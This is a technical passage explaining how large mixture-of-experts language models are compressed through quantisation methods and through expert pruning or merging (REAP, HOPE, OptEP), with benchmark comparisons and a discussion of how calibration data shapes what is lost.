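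Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, a dense Meta model from 2022. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The original model scored 8.34. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised this to 8.37, while plain rounding raised it to 10.54, worse than an uncompressed model less than a tenth of the size. At 3 bits, GPTQ scored 8.68, while plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300.

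**AWQ** protects the weights that receive large inputs. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), a study of models that write code, explains that protecting just 1% of the weights can greatly reduce the error. AWQ does this without storing those weights in more bits. It multiplies them by a constant before rounding and divides their inputs by the same constant, which keeps the product the same but reduces the rounding error.

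In the block above, AWQ might double 0.12 to 0.24 and halve the input it multiplies. The largest weight is still 0.50, so the scale doesn't change. The doubled weight rounds to 0.214, which has the same effect as 0.107 with the original input. The error falls from 0.023 to 0.013. AWQ chooses the constants to keep the layer's output close to the original, and by default it gives each group of 128 weights its own scale, according to *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025). The original paper, *AWQ* (2023), reports that the method does not overfit the calibration text, so the model also keeps its abilities on other kinds of text.

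**Importance-weighted GGUF** formats use a simpler idea. A llama.cpp tool runs the calibration text through the model and produces an importance matrix, or "imatrix", which gives each input channel a number based on how large its values usually are. *gguf and imatrix*, an explanation on a personal blog, gives the error that the software then minimises in each block:

block error = Σ (restored weight − original weight)² × importance of its input

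The software tries different scales for the block and keeps the one with the lowest total error. Unlike GPTQ, it doesn't adjust one weight to make up for the error in another.

The table compares the costs. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter model come from *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), and the figure for a 175-billion-parameter model comes from Frantar and colleagues.

| Method | Calibration text | Time and hardware |
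|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | None | Little more than copying the file, on any processor |
| GPTQ | Yes | 8 billion parameters: 10 minutes, 16 GB of graphics memory. 175 billion: 4.2 hours on one 80 GB card |
| AWQ | Yes | 8 billion parameters: 16.5 minutes, 42 GB of graphics memory |
| GGUF with imatrix | Yes | One pass of the text through the model, then rounding on an ordinary processor |

GPTQ's running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model. If AWQ's does too, it would need about six hours for 175 billion parameters. GPTQ loads only one part of the model at a time, so it could process OPT-175B on one card even though the 16-bit weights take up more than 300 GB. People can skip the calibration run by using someone else's importance matrix. Unsloth, for example, publishes the one it made for Qwen3.8-27B, a dense Alibaba model.

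### Mixed precision

Compressed files rarely use the same number of bits throughout. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, notes in its documentation that mixing formats well lowers the error considerably while using slightly more bits per weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, the routed experts usually get the fewest bits, while attention, the shared experts and the router get more.

This works so well for Kimi K3 because its routed experts contain 2.72 trillion of its 2.8 trillion weights, as calculated in the previous section. In the IQ1_S format, the experts take up about 531 GB. The other 80 billion weights take up 85 GB at 8.5 bits each, and compressing them to IQ1_S as well would save less than 70 GB. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a compressed release by a Hugging Face user, uses IQ1_S for the experts and a 4-bit or 8-bit format for the rest.

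The extra bits go to the parts where errors do the most damage. A rounding error in attention or the shared experts affects every token, while one in a routed expert directly affects only the tokens that the router sends there. If the router scores two experts at 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny error can reverse their order, so that the layer runs a different expert. The router is also so small that keeping it at 16 bits adds almost nothing to the model's size.

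A dense model uses nearly all of its weights for every token, so cutting most of them to 1 or 2 bits would add errors to every token.

### Experts that the calibration text rarely reaches

The routed experts are also the hardest part to calibrate. Frantar and colleagues calibrated with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from random web pages, or 262,144 tokens in total. In a dense model, every weight processes all of these tokens. In Kimi K3, which selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, the average expert would process about 4,700, and an expert selected a tenth as often would process about 470.

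GPTQ cannot work properly with only 470 examples, because each of K3's experts receives 3,584 input numbers per token and so few examples cannot show how those inputs vary together. An expert that mostly handles Korean text or an unusual programming language may not run at all if the calibration text is ordinary English. People who use that language would then get the least accurate rounding, and a test on English text would not detect it.

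When the calibration text misses part of a model, llama.cpp (2025) warns the user and fills the gaps with neutral values, so the affected weights all count equally, much as in plain rounding. Longer and more varied text helps avoid this. Benazir and colleagues also mention MoEQuant, a method that selects calibration text to reach the experts more evenly.

Von Rad and colleagues suspect that current quantisation methods are poorly adapted to mixtures of experts. They found that quantisation preserved perplexity less well in an MoE model than in dense ones, though they tested only one MoE model. Calibrating with mathematics and science problems instead of web text did not significantly improve their quantised models' reasoning.

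### Models trained for 4 bits

A developer can also prepare a model for rounding before release. In quantisation-aware training, the software keeps a precise copy of the weights but rounds them each time it runs the model, so the model's errors include those caused by rounding. It then adjusts the precise copy to reduce the errors. A small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives no useful direction for adjustment, so the software calculates each change as if rounding were smooth. By the end of training, the weights work well in rounded form, and the developer can publish that version.

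According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 from supervised fine-tuning onwards with the weights stored in the MXFP4 format and the activations rounded to 8 bits. The release keeps attention at 16 bits.

MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, which can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two, bringing the total to 4.25 bits per weight. The available values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. For the example block, the scale would be 1/8 and the restored weights would be 0.125, −0.50, 0.25 and 0. The smaller weight of 0.12 is restored more accurately than before, and 0.31 less accurately.

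NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses the same 4-bit numbers in blocks of 16. Its scales do not have to be powers of two, so they fit each block better. Including the scales, it takes about 4.5 bits per weight. The Chinese company MiniMax chose NVFP4 for the experts in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, a model with 428 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. According to Unsloth's guide to running the model, *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, MiniMax used quantisation-aware training for attention and the routed experts.

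Because these releases are already compressed, other people can shrink them less. Unsloth's guide to Kimi K3 gives 594 GB for its 1-bit version, 62% less than the 1.56 TB release. Unsloth's 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B is 89% smaller than the 16-bit original. Most of the difference between these percentages comes from the precision of the original releases. At 16 bits, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB, and the 1-bit version would also be 89% smaller.

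Further compression also has to start from already rounded weights. According to Atomic Chat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, another set of compressed versions, Moonshot published the model only in MXFP4, so Atomic Chat converted it to 8 bits first and made the smaller files from that copy. Quantisation-aware training prepared the model for MXFP4's values, but a 1-bit or 2-bit format cannot reproduce most of them.

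### How closely a compressed model matches the original

The usual quick test is top-1 agreement, which is how often the original and compressed models rank the same token as most likely to come next when given the same text. The table gives Unsloth's measurements of its own files, with actual bits per weight calculated from file size.

| Model | Unsloth's label | File size | Actual bits per weight | Top-1 agreement |
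|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1-bit | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | 72% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 1-bit | 129.4 GB | 2.4 | 89.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2-bit | 861.3 GB | 2.5 | 90% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 2-bit | 143.9 GB | 2.7 | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 4-bit | 249.4 GB | 4.7 | 98.0% |

A file's size in bits per weight is clearly a better guide to its agreement than its label. MiniMax's "1-bit" file uses 2.4 bits per weight, about as many as Kimi K3's "2-bit" file, and the two files have almost the same agreement, though the comparison is approximate because the test texts may differ. Judged by the labels alone, MiniMax's model would seem to tolerate 1-bit compression far better than K3.

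Agreement also varies with the kind of text, which the average doesn't show. The 2-bit MiniMax file matches the original on 95.7% of tokens in mathematics but only 88.5% in general chat, probably because the next step of a calculation often has only one correct form, while a chat reply can continue in many ways. For languages other than English, agreement rises from 90.8% at 3 bits to 97.6% at 4 bits.

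Even a lossless copy of a model may not agree with the original on every token. Unsloth describes its largest MiniMax file as a lossless conversion of the release, yet the file agrees with the original on only 97.8% of tokens in general chat. Different software may add numbers in a different order or round intermediate results differently, which can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. The 4-bit file agrees on 97.3% of tokens in the same text, so compression probably accounts for only about half a percentage point of its disagreement.

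### What agreement per token leaves out

Even with 98% agreement on each token, the two models can diverge over the many tokens of an answer. If disagreements were independent, the chance of 32 tokens in a row matching would be 0.98³², or 52%. At 89.9% agreement, it would be about 3%. Real disagreements are not independent, since they cluster where several continuations are plausible. Once the compressed model picks a different token, it also continues from a different text. The usual test does not measure this effect because it gives both models the same text throughout.

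Top-1 agreement also ignores how sure the model was. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens:

KL = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the compressed model's. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Two examples with three possible tokens show what this measure adds.

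| Original probabilities | Compressed probabilities | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | No | 0.003 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | Yes | 0.42 |

The first case counts as a disagreement, although the model barely changed. The second counts as a match, although a token that the original model would almost never have chosen is now nearly as likely as the top one. Software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as most chat programs do, would behave very differently in the second case.

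Unsloth now also runs a longer test called Divergence-300. The original and compressed models each receive 300 prompts from outside Unsloth's calibration data, including coding and agent tasks, competition mathematics, long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. Each model writes 32 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and Unsloth compares the results. The comparison includes the effect of early differences on later tokens.

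However, a compressed model's output can differ from the original's and still be correct. "The total is 12" and "That makes 12" share almost no tokens, and both are correct. A program can also differ from the original in only one token and fail because of it. To find out whether the compressed model can still do the work, someone has to give it tasks and check the answers.

### Scores on actual tasks

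Benazir and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Sony AI tested two Alibaba MoE models at 16 bits and in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format. Compression reduced the first from 61 GB to 19 GB and the second from 69 GB to 21 GB. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit | 4-bit | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 93.9 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
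| BFCL v3 (using tools) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| RULER (long context) | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 83.3 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

The largest drop, in coding, is two of 164 problems for each model, which could easily be chance. A good result for one model doesn't guarantee the same for another. In the wider group of ten MoE models, 4-bit compression raised perplexity by less than 1% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 4% in MiniMax-M2 and 13% in Step-3.5-Flash.

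NVIDIA (2026) tested Kimi K3 on longer agent tasks before and after converting it from MXFP4 to NVFP4 and reducing most of the attention weights to 8 bits. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests software work at a command line, went from 80.3% to 80.2%. The score on a customer-service test with tools fell from 80.6% to 79.8%, and the score on a long-context test rose from 74.4% to 74.9%. NVIDIA sells the chips that the converted version runs on. The experts stayed at about 4 bits, so the results are weak evidence of how smaller versions would perform.

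Quantisation seems to lower scores more in other languages than in English. Von Rad and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ. Its score on MMLU, which is in English, stayed at 61.4%, but its score on a similar test in 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 49.3%. With AWQ, the multilingual score fell only to 54.2%. Reasoning also got worse. The score on a set of harder mathematics problems fell from 30.2% to 19.8% with GPTQ and to 22.0% with AWQ. Qwen-2.5-7B lost much less on both the multilingual and mathematics tests, so the damage depends on the model.

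Kurt tested the same Llama model in GGUF formats and found that scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, began to drop noticeably at 3 bits. The original scored 77.6%, the 4-bit Q4_K_M version 77.4%, the medium 3-bit version 73.2% and the small 3-bit version 68.3%. But the small version lost less than a point on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Mathematics probably suffers more because each answer takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the rest.

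Perplexity would not have predicted all of the differences in benchmark scores. Two of Kurt's 5-bit versions had the same perplexity but scored 79.1% and 75.7% on GSM8K. The 79.1% is higher than the original model's score, which is more likely to be noise than a benefit of rounding.

There is less independent evidence for the 1-bit and 2-bit versions that bring the largest models within reach of a home computer. Benazir and colleagues found that a 1-bit format sharply raised perplexity. A second Hugging Face page called *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers a 330 GB version and reports the same HumanEval score as the original, 94.5%, but a fall from 85% to 79.5% on MMLU. Its uploader has not explained the method. The page lists the format as IQ1_S with every expert present, but the experts alone would take up about 531 GB in standard IQ1_S. Until someone else tests the file, its scores are weak evidence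 that a model of this size works at about 1 bit per weight.

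## Removing and merging experts

Expert pruning deletes whole experts and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Quantisation instead makes every weight less precise, and below about 2 bits the errors become hard to control. Nearly all of Kimi K3's weights are in its routed experts, so deleting half of those experts would nearly halve the model's size. The model would use as many weights per token as before, because the router would still select 16 experts in every layer.

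Expert merging also leaves fewer experts, but it averages the weights of several experts into one instead of discarding some. Earlier studies found that merged models did better than pruned ones on multiple-choice tests. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) found that pruned models did better on tasks that require the model to generate text. Newer methods are now usually compared with the paper's pruning method, REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning).

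### How REAP chooses experts

REAP involves no training, only a run of the original model on calibration text:

1. The software runs the calibration text through the model.
2. Whenever the router selects an expert, the software records the expert's gate weight and the size of its output.
3. It multiplies the two and averages the results for each expert, which gives the expert's score.
4. It deletes the lowest-scoring experts, taking the same share from every layer.
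5. It deletes the matching rows from the routers, so that they can no longer select the missing experts.

The score of expert j is

S_j = (1/N_j) × Σ g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖, summed over the N_j tokens routed to expert j

Here g_j(x) is the gate weight, and ‖f_j(x)‖ is the norm of the expert's output (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). An expert scores low if it adds little to the layer's output even when the router selects it.

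*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the program lowers k only in layers where fewer than k experts remain. In other layers, the next-best expert replaces a missing one, so each token still gets k experts. Pruning normally leaves shared experts in place.

### A busy expert and a rare one

Suppose the router sends 1,000 calibration tokens to expert A and 20 to expert B. A's mean contribution (gate weight times output norm) is 0.2, and B's is 1.5.

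| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens handled | 1,000 | 20 | B |
| Total contribution | 200 | 30 | B |
| Mean contribution (REAP's score) | 0.2 | 1.5 | A |

Methods that count how often each expert is used, or add up its contributions, delete expert B. REAP deletes expert A because its score does not depend on how often the router selects an expert.

Deleting B makes sense if the model will only process text like the calibration text and a few bad tokens do no harm. It affects only 20 tokens and keeps an expert that runs 50 times as often. Keeping B, as REAP does, is better if the rare tokens matter a lot. One wrong token can make a program fail, while a small error in each of A's 1,000 tokens may change nothing.

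Which expert to remove also depends on how error is measured. Researchers usually square errors, which gives large ones more weight. If every token's contribution is close to the mean, deleting A causes a total squared error of 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 and deleting B causes 20 × 1.5² = 45, so deleting B now causes slightly more error. However, B's score comes from only 20 tokens and could change a lot with different calibration text. An expert that receives no calibration tokens has no score.

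### Why merging adds an error

Lasby and colleagues argue that merging experts, unlike pruning them, removes the router's ability to weight each remaining expert separately for each token.

Suppose that the router selects experts i and j for a token, and let r be i's share of their combined gate weight. Together they contribute

(g_i + g_j) × (r · f_i + (1 − r) · f_j)

The share r changes from token to token. A merged expert has one fixed set of weights, so it can only supply a fixed mix, with some constant α in place of r. The squared error for that token is

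(g_i + g_j)² × (r − α)² × ‖f_i − f_j‖²

The best α is the average of r, but the error disappears only if r never varies or the two experts always produce the same output.

In the table, expert i always outputs 1 and expert j always outputs −1, whereas real outputs are vectors of thousands of numbers. For simplicity, the last row leaves out the replacement expert and the adjustment of the other gate weights.

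| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights of i and j | 0.36 and 0.04 | 0.04 and 0.36 |
| Original contribution | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| After merging i and j equally | 0 | 0 |
| After deleting j | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Merging removes the pair's contribution to both tokens. Pruning leaves the output for token 1 almost right but the output for token 2 badly wrong. The total squared error is 0.20 for merging and 0.13 for pruning, though the replacement expert could raise or lower the pruning error.

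The argument implies that merging should do worst in models with many small experts, whose routers vary the mix most. Consistent with this, merging reduced the measured spread among the experts' average outputs by a factor of up to 100 in the late layers of such models, while the experts left after pruning kept their original positions. The argument treats averaging two experts' weights as if it averaged their outputs, which is only roughly true. It also doesn't prove that pruning is always better, and Lasby and colleagues do not claim that it does.

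Experts are also harder to average than whole models. Merging two fine-tuned versions of the same model often works because their weights are still close together. Lasby and colleagues found that experts grouped for merging were much further apart than a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. One merging method left many experts unmerged and put the rest into a few groups of dozens each, which makes it partly a form of pruning.

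Merging is also harder than pruning for models that are already quantised, such as Kimi K3. The software has to combine weights that have different scales and then quantise the result again, whereas pruning only deletes the expert and its scales.

### Pruning against merging in tests

Lasby and colleagues compressed seven models with between 22 billion and 1 trillion parameters and did not train them afterwards. The table shows how Qwen3-30B-A3B performed after each method cut its experts per layer from 128 to 64. M-SMoE merges experts that the router weights similarly, and HC-SMoE merges those with similar average outputs. The calibration text for each column came from the same field as its tests, except for the multiple-choice column, which used code.

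| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Coding | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Merging, HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| Merging, M-SMoE | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| Pruning, least-used experts | 45.2 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Pruning, REAP | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |

The model merged with HC-SMoE has the best multiple-choice score of the compressed models, but it can no longer write a story. In these multiple-choice tests, the software reads the probability of each answer in a single pass and the model generates no text, so errors can't build up. When Lasby and colleagues had the merged models write, the text was more repetitive and diverged faster from the original model's predictions as it got longer. Earlier studies favoured merging because they relied on multiple-choice tests and perplexity.

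Merging methods may still improve. Benazir and colleagues compared REAP with REAM, a merging method from 2026, after using each to remove a quarter of the experts from a later version of the same model. Their average scores over seven tests were almost equal: 77.1 for REAP and 76.5 for REAM. REAM did better at using tools and at school mathematics, but it scored 73.2 on coding, compared with 81.1 for REAP.

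### Halving the largest models

The best-known results for REAP are for Qwen3-Coder-480B, an Alibaba programming model, and Kimi K2, which Lasby and colleagues pruned in a 4-bit version. They used code, examples of tool use and records of agents fixing software as calibration data.

| | Original | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder-480B** | | | |
| Coding | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
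| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| Using tools | 69.0 | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| Multiple choice | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| **Kimi K2** | | | |
| Coding | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Using tools | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Kimi K2 scores as well on coding tests after half its experts are removed, within the noise of those tests. Lasby and colleagues call this result near-lossless, which is accurate for code generation. But the same model lost 14 points on multiple-choice questions and 10 on tool use, and its score on conversations with several rounds of tool calls fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.0% to 69.6%.

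The choice of which experts to remove is crucial when deleting half of them. When Lasby and colleagues deleted the least-used half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts instead, the model's coding score fell to 1.0%.

### HOPE: experts that work in pairs

REAP scores each expert separately, although a layer adds up the outputs of several experts for each token. If two experts often run for the same tokens, deleting both removes two of the outputs summed for those tokens.

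Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, address this with a method called HOPE, developed at Amazon. During calibration, it fills in a table F for each layer, with a row and a column for every expert:

F_ij = average of g_i(x) · ‖f_i(x)‖ × g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖, over the tokens routed to both i and j

Each diagonal entry describes a single expert, and each of the other entries describes a pair. The software then looks for the set of experts whose entries, including those for every pair within the set, have the smallest sum. This takes one or two seconds per layer.

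Suppose the software must delete two of three experts, A, B and C, whose diagonal entries are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. A and B often run together, so the entry for that pair is 0.8. The other two pairs each have an entry of 0.1. Each pair counts twice because it appears in the table as both ij and ji.

| Experts deleted | Single entries | Pair entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
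| A and C | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

REAP would delete A and B, the two lowest scorers, while HOPE would delete A and C. If the pair entries were all zero, HOPE would also delete A and B, which is why Tseng and colleagues describe REAP as a special case of HOPE. The match isn't exact, because HOPE averages the squared contributions and REAP averages the contributions themselves, but in their test HOPE selected the same experts as REAP when the pair entries were set to zero. In GLM-4.5-Air, a model from Z.AI, the pair entries were on average a third as large as the diagonal ones, which is too large to ignore.

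Tseng and colleagues compared five pruning methods on GLM-4.5-Air and two Alibaba models with 35 and 122 billion parameters. They used two sets of calibration data and removed between 10% and 50% of the experts, which gave 54 comparisons. HOPE ranked first in 39% of the comparisons and REAP in 15%. At the highest pruning rates, HOPE's average rank was 1.58 and REAP's was 2.42. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer software tasks, HOPE beat REAP every time at those rates, by 2.8 percentage points on average and 6.1 at most. Its advantage was smaller on simple factual recall, and in its worst comparison it was 4.5 points behind the best method.

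HOPE multiplies the sizes of two experts' outputs and ignores their directions. It therefore treats two experts that cancel each other out as if they reinforced each other, even though deleting both would do little harm.

### Reconstructing the layer's output

A more direct approach is to compare the layer's output before and after pruning and keep the set of experts that best preserves it. With eight experts per layer, as in Mixtral, there are 70 ways to keep four, and a computer can try them all. With 128 experts, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64, which is too many to try.

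*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by multiplying each expert's gate weight by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. The method, OptEP, adjusts all the factors in a layer together to reproduce the original output as closely as possible, then keeps the experts with the highest factors. If two experts do nearly the same job, raising the factor for one makes the other less useful, which scoring each expert separately would miss. A weighted version gives more importance to tokens that use rare experts, so that the most used experts do not dominate the result.

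OptEP can also adjust the weights of the remaining experts to make up for the removed ones. This is a limited form of retraining, so the table shows its effect separately from the effect of choosing experts better. All the models have 128 routed experts per layer, and the coding test is LiveCodeBench.

| Model and task | Experts kept | Original | REAP | OptEP, selection only | OptEP, weights adjusted |
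|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, mathematics | 64 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, mathematics | 32 | 97.6 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, coding | 64 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, coding | 48 | 66.7 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 32 | 97.9 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, coding | 64 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 56.2 |

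For the Qwen model, the choice of method matters much more when only a quarter or three eighths of the experts remain than when half do, where it hardly matters. Across the four models they tested, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report gains over the best earlier method of up to 12.3 points from better selection alone, and up to 16.2 points when the weights are also adjusted.

GLM-4.5-Air lost 15 points in coding when REAP removed half its experts, even though the pruning was calibrated on code. The near-lossless results for Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B therefore don't extend to every model or every coding test.

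Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also worked under favourable conditions. They pruned a separate model for each task, calibrated only on examples that the original model had solved correctly, and tested only mathematics and coding. The largest models needed eight data-centre graphics cards.

### Cutting some layers more than others

All the pruning methods described so far remove the same share of experts from every layer, although some layers may be able to lose more than others. Non-uniform pruning lets the share vary by layer. DiEP learns how many experts each layer should keep, and EvoESAP searches for a good distribution across layers.

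There is little evidence that this helps. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues could run DiEP only on the small Mixtral model, where it had no clear advantage. With half the experts removed, DiEP scored 10.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 11.5% for REAP and 12.9% for OptEP's selection. The original model scored 47.6%, so all three methods severely damaged it. Deleting four of Mixtral's eight experts leaves the router few to choose from. With a quarter removed, DiEP scored slightly higher than REAP on GSM8K and slightly lower on coding.

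Goel and colleagues also criticise REAP for treating layers separately, but they still cut every layer equally. Their method, MAESTRO, counts how often tokens that use one expert go on to use another in the next layer. It treats these counts as a Markov chain (a random process in which each step depends only on the one before) and deletes the experts that the chain visits least in the long run.

As Goel and colleagues define the chain, however, an expert's long-run share of visits should equal its share of use in the calibration run, because each selection of an expert adds the same number of steps into it and out of it. MAESTRO would then amount to counting how often each expert is used on text the model itself has written. Goel and colleagues report that with half the experts removed, MAESTRO kept 93.4% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score, against 90.3% for REAP, and had a similar lead on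 gpt-oss-20b. If the two shares are equal, that lead must come from something other than information about several layers, perhaps from the calibration text.

They also briefly retrained every pruned model before testing it. With this retraining, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 79% of its average score even after losing a random half of its experts, though a model can partly pass most of the tests by guessing. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues found that, without retraining, the same kind of random deletion left the model unable to solve any problem in a standard mathematics test.

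### Calibration data determine what is lost

All of these scores depend on the calibration text. Unsuitable text only makes some weights less accurate in quantisation, but it can cause pruning to remove an entire expert.

The effect is largest for coding. Lasby and colleagues pruned the same models once with programming examples and once with general web text. Coding scores collapsed in the models pruned with web text, and several of them could no longer write coherent answers and scored zero.

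Benazir and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison that varied only the calibration text. They used REAP to remove 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then quantised each pruned model to 4 bits.

| Calibration text | MMLU-R (knowledge) | HumanEval (coding) | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 82.7 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Code only | 79.6 | 66.5 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics only | 80.4 | 72.0 | 56.0 |
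| REAP's standard mixture | 81.1 | 71.3 | 53.9 |

The original model scored 86.3 on the knowledge test. After pruning, the score fell by 3.6 points with general text as calibration data and by 6.7 points with code, the largest drop of the four. This supports the claim that pruning on code damages general knowledge, but it comes from one model and one run. The choice of calibration data also explains only part of the damage, since the score fell even with general text.

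The larger losses in Lasby and colleagues' tests fit this pattern. When REAP removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts using code as the calibration data, the model's coding score fell by less than two points, but its MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 49.6%. Calibrating on general web text instead usually raised multiple-choice scores only slightly. Most of the lost knowledge was probably in the deleted experts whichever text was used to choose them, and half as many experts can store less.

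The calibration text most like the test doesn't always preserve the score best. In Benazir and colleagues' comparison, calibrating on mathematics preserved the HumanEval score better than calibrating on code. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, general text gave 52.4% and the standard mixture 14.8%. The reversal between two similar tests suggests that some of the scores reflect the format of the answers as much as the ability to program.

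Calibrating on a broad mixture of text avoids the worst failures but usually preserves each field less well than calibrating on specialised text. People who download a pruned model therefore need to know what text its publisher used, because a good coding score is weak evidence that the model has kept its medical knowledge or its Korean.

### Pruning and quantisation compared

Benazir and colleagues also tested pruned versions of ten models, with and without quantisation. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

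| Model | Pruned with REAP | 4-bit, all experts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29% | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 29% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 51% | 2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 79% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 94% | 4% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 138% | 13% |

Pruning did far more damage than quantisation in every case, although it saved much less space. Pruning made Qwen3-30B-A3B 28% smaller, while quantisation made it 70% smaller. The pruned model's average task score fell from 81.4 to 77.1, while the 4-bit quantised model scored 81.3. Most of the pruned model's losses were in knowledge (84.7 to 74.2) and coding (93.9 to 81.1), and its scores for mathematics and long documents did not fall.

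Perplexity on Wikipedia text probably overstates the harm to a model pruned for coding, since the deleted experts may be the ones the model used for such text. The order of the models in the table is also uncertain, because Benazir and colleagues took the pruned versions from several publishers, who had not all removed the same share of the experts. The models' names suggest that one version of Qwen3-Coder had shrunk from 30 to 25 billion parameters and one of Kimi-Linear from 48 to 35 billion.

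Even so, results for one model don't reliably predict results for another. Removing a similar share of the weights lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score across the seven tasks by more than four points, but lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by less than one. Size doesn't predict the damage either, as the 235-billion-parameter model was damaged more than both.

Pruning becomes more useful after 4-bit quantisation, which provides the easy savings. Lasby and colleagues compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B in several ways and tested the compressed versions on coding.

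| Version | Size relative to original | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, all experts | 100% | 81.4 |
| 16-bit, half the experts | 50% | 78.0 |
| 4-bit, all experts | 25% | 80.5 |
| 4-bit, half the experts | 12.5% | 77.6 |
| 2-bit | 12.5% | 28.6 |

The 4-bit model with all its experts is half the size of the pruned 16-bit model and scores higher. To shrink the model below its 4-bit size, however, deleting half the experts worked far better in this comparison than going to 2 bits. The 2-bit version used AWQ, and the mixed formats described in the previous section might have done better. The comparison also covers only coding, the ability for which REAP had chosen the experts.

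At 4 bits, the damage from pruning and quantisation is close to additive. In one model, pruning 20% of the experts raised perplexity from 6.8 to 8.7, and pruning 50% raised it to 15.8. Quantising to 4 bits afterwards added a further 0.1 after 20% pruning and 0.4 after 50%, so the more heavily pruned model was somewhat more sensitive to rounding.

Unlike quantisation, pruning hardly changes the speed for a single user, because each token still uses k experts. On a data-centre graphics card, Benazir and colleagues measured pruned models at 0.94 to 1.03 times the original speed and 4-bit models at 1.38 to 1.51 times. A host that serves many people at once should gain more. By the formula given earlier, 128 simultaneous users of Kimi K2 would need about 358 of its 384 experts in each layer. If half the experts were removed, they would need nearly all of the remaining 192, so the processor would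 read little more than half as many expert weights. A home user gains speed mainly if the pruned model fits in fast memory and the program no longer has to fetch experts from a slower drive.

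## Retraining and recombining compressed models

Quantisation and pruning at best preserve what a model can already do, but further training or combining parts of several models can add abilities. Both methods start from published weights, so the original developer has already paid for most of the training.

### Adapters

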